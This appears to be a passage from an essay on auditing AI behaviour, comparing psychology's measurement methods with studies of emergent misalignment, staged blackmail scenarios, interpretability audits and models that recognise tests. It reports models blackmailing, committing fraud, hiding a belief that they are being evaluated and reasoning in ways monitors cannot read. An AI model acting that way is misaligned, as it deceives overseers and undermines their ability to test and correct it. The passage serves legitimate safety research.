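The best evidence that good conduct can spread too comes from Kutasov and colleagues, who nearly eliminated agents' misconduct by training models on chat advice about users' dilemmas. Training on scenarios like the test had left misconduct at 15 percent, but adding more ethical reasoning to the example responses lowered it to about 3 percent, and to about 1 percent with nearly three times as much data. The effect of the advice data also depended on how well the responses explained the advice. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution, misconduct rose to 19 percent.

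Kutasov and colleagues found that models trained on close imitations of the staged scenarios did not improve on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such training, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the scenarios. The training made the scenarios less informative as a test without making the model much safer. The model trained on users' dilemmas, however, did better in a broader audit.

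Lindsey, who works at the same company, is more pessimistic. He writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. He gives no count of successes and failures, and his team investigates cases that went wrong, so it may see more of the failures. But Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on smaller or older models and measured success mainly with a few staged scenarios. Their results show that good conduct can spread widely when training is designed for it, though Lindsey's judgment suggests that developers can't rely on this.

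The evidence doesn't establish that bad dispositions spread more easily than good ones, because the comparison isn't fair. Researchers chose the 13 harmful datasets because such data had already produced broad misconduct, and they started with models that mostly behaved well and so had plenty of room to get worse. A fair test would train similar models on good and bad examples of the same narrow task and measure how broadly each changed the models' behavior.

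### Repeating the situation and looking inside

Milgram could not test the same man twice, because a man who knew the shocks were fake would not have been a comparable participant. A model can face the identical situation thousands of times with no memory of earlier runs. This largely removes the limit that Epstein's formula places on predicting one further act, if researchers can reproduce the situation they care about. They can then estimate how often the model misbehaves in that situation instead of guessing from its ordinary conduct.

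Repeated runs also make rare acts easier to detect. An agent that commits fraud once in a thousand jobs would probably commit none in AgentHabit's 258 runs. If the same rate applied across 3,000 runs, the chance of seeing no fraud would be only 5 percent. But running one prompt 3,000 times would not show how the model reacts to different wording.

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that activations recorded before harmful fine-tuning could predict how well a model would score on particular questions afterwards. Psychologists cannot use a brain scan taken before a child has a bad lesson to predict which questions the child will later answer badly.

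In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) turned activations into readable text. Their method trains two copies of a model together. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. A description scores higher when the reconstruction is closer to the original, so the first copy learns to include the information needed for reconstruction.

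The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so a fluent description can still be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods. They also tested the tool on a model that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave. Auditing agents that used the tool outperformed those that didn't.

Examining a model's internals matters more as models write out less of their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. In Okamoto and colleagues' purchasing experiment, an overseer who read the replies could catch most violations, but this safeguard works only while models keep mentioning the rules they break.

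### When a model recognizes a test

Repeated testing gives a precise but misleading estimate of how a model behaves in real use if the model behaves differently in tests. Suppose a model commits fraud in 5 percent of real jobs that offer the chance, recognizes nine tests out of ten, and never commits fraud in a test it recognizes. Its measured rate will be 0.5 percent. A hundred thousand more runs would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 5 percent.

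Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their method in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. An auditor who read only the model's words would have missed them. These cases don't establish how much the belief changed what the model did. To find that out, researchers would have to suppress or strengthen the belief inside the model and compare how it behaves.

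Models can also recognize a scenario because descriptions of it were in their training data. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this by testing models whose pretraining had finished before Anthropic published the blackmail scenarios. Psychologists have the same problem with famous experiments, but they can look for volunteers who have never heard of Milgram, while a new model may have been trained on nearly everything published about earlier tests.

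Recognizing a test can make a model look worse as well as better. If a model treats an obviously staged dilemma as fiction, as Kutasov and colleagues suspect, and continues it as an AI in a thriller would, the test overstates how badly the model would behave in a real office. An auditor who learns that a model noticed the test still has to work out which way the result is biased. Milgram's experiments had a similar problem, since some participants suspected that the shocks were fake, which probably made them more willing to continue.

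### Does human psychology mislead about machines?

A critic of the comparison can accept that models write like people and still object that calling a model "kind" or "deceptive" creates expectations that nobody has checked. Trait words are useful for people because certain kinds of behavior tend to occur together in them, partly because of memory, reputation and a single life history. A model has none of these in the usual form, and its developer can change one habit in an afternoon without changing the others. The human population also changes slowly, so a correlation measured in 1979 may still be informative, whereas most models measured in 2025 are obsolete by the end of 2026.

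This critic can find good examples in research on emergent misalignment. Domingues and colleagues cite work by Gupta and colleagues, who rescored the same outputs and found that the reported misalignment rate changed substantially with the choice of judge and cutoff. The original scoring method also failed to separate bad conduct from a general loss of ability. A researcher who already thinks the model has turned evil may not look for a more ordinary explanation.

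Developers deliberately build models around human ideas of character, which gives some reason to use trait words to describe how a model behaves. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because the company expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default and thinks some humanlike qualities may be desirable. But the document describes what Anthropic intends and expects, and it warns that Claude may not live up to that description.

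A better defense of the precedent doesn't require models to resemble people. Epstein's formula contains nothing about memory, motives or personality, so it would apply equally to repeated readings from a faulty thermometer. The same is true of the advice to match the question to the act, to sample many situations, and to keep differences between individuals separate from changes within one. Domingues and colleagues had to make similar corrections because they were judging a system from a sample of its behavior. They replaced eight questions with thousands, scored behaviors separately, and measured each model before and after training.

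The critic can reply that these methods only work if the sample resembles the cases that matter, and that a model, unlike a thermometer, might behave differently when someone is checking it. Psychologists have faced this problem with people since LaPiere kept notes without telling his companions, and they responded by hiding the measurement or observing people in ordinary life. Auditors can do the same by studying records of real use, but those records can't cover a kind of job that no model has done yet. To predict how a model will do such a job, an auditor needs a theory of how training shapes conduct in new settings, which neither the statistics nor the old trait words provide.
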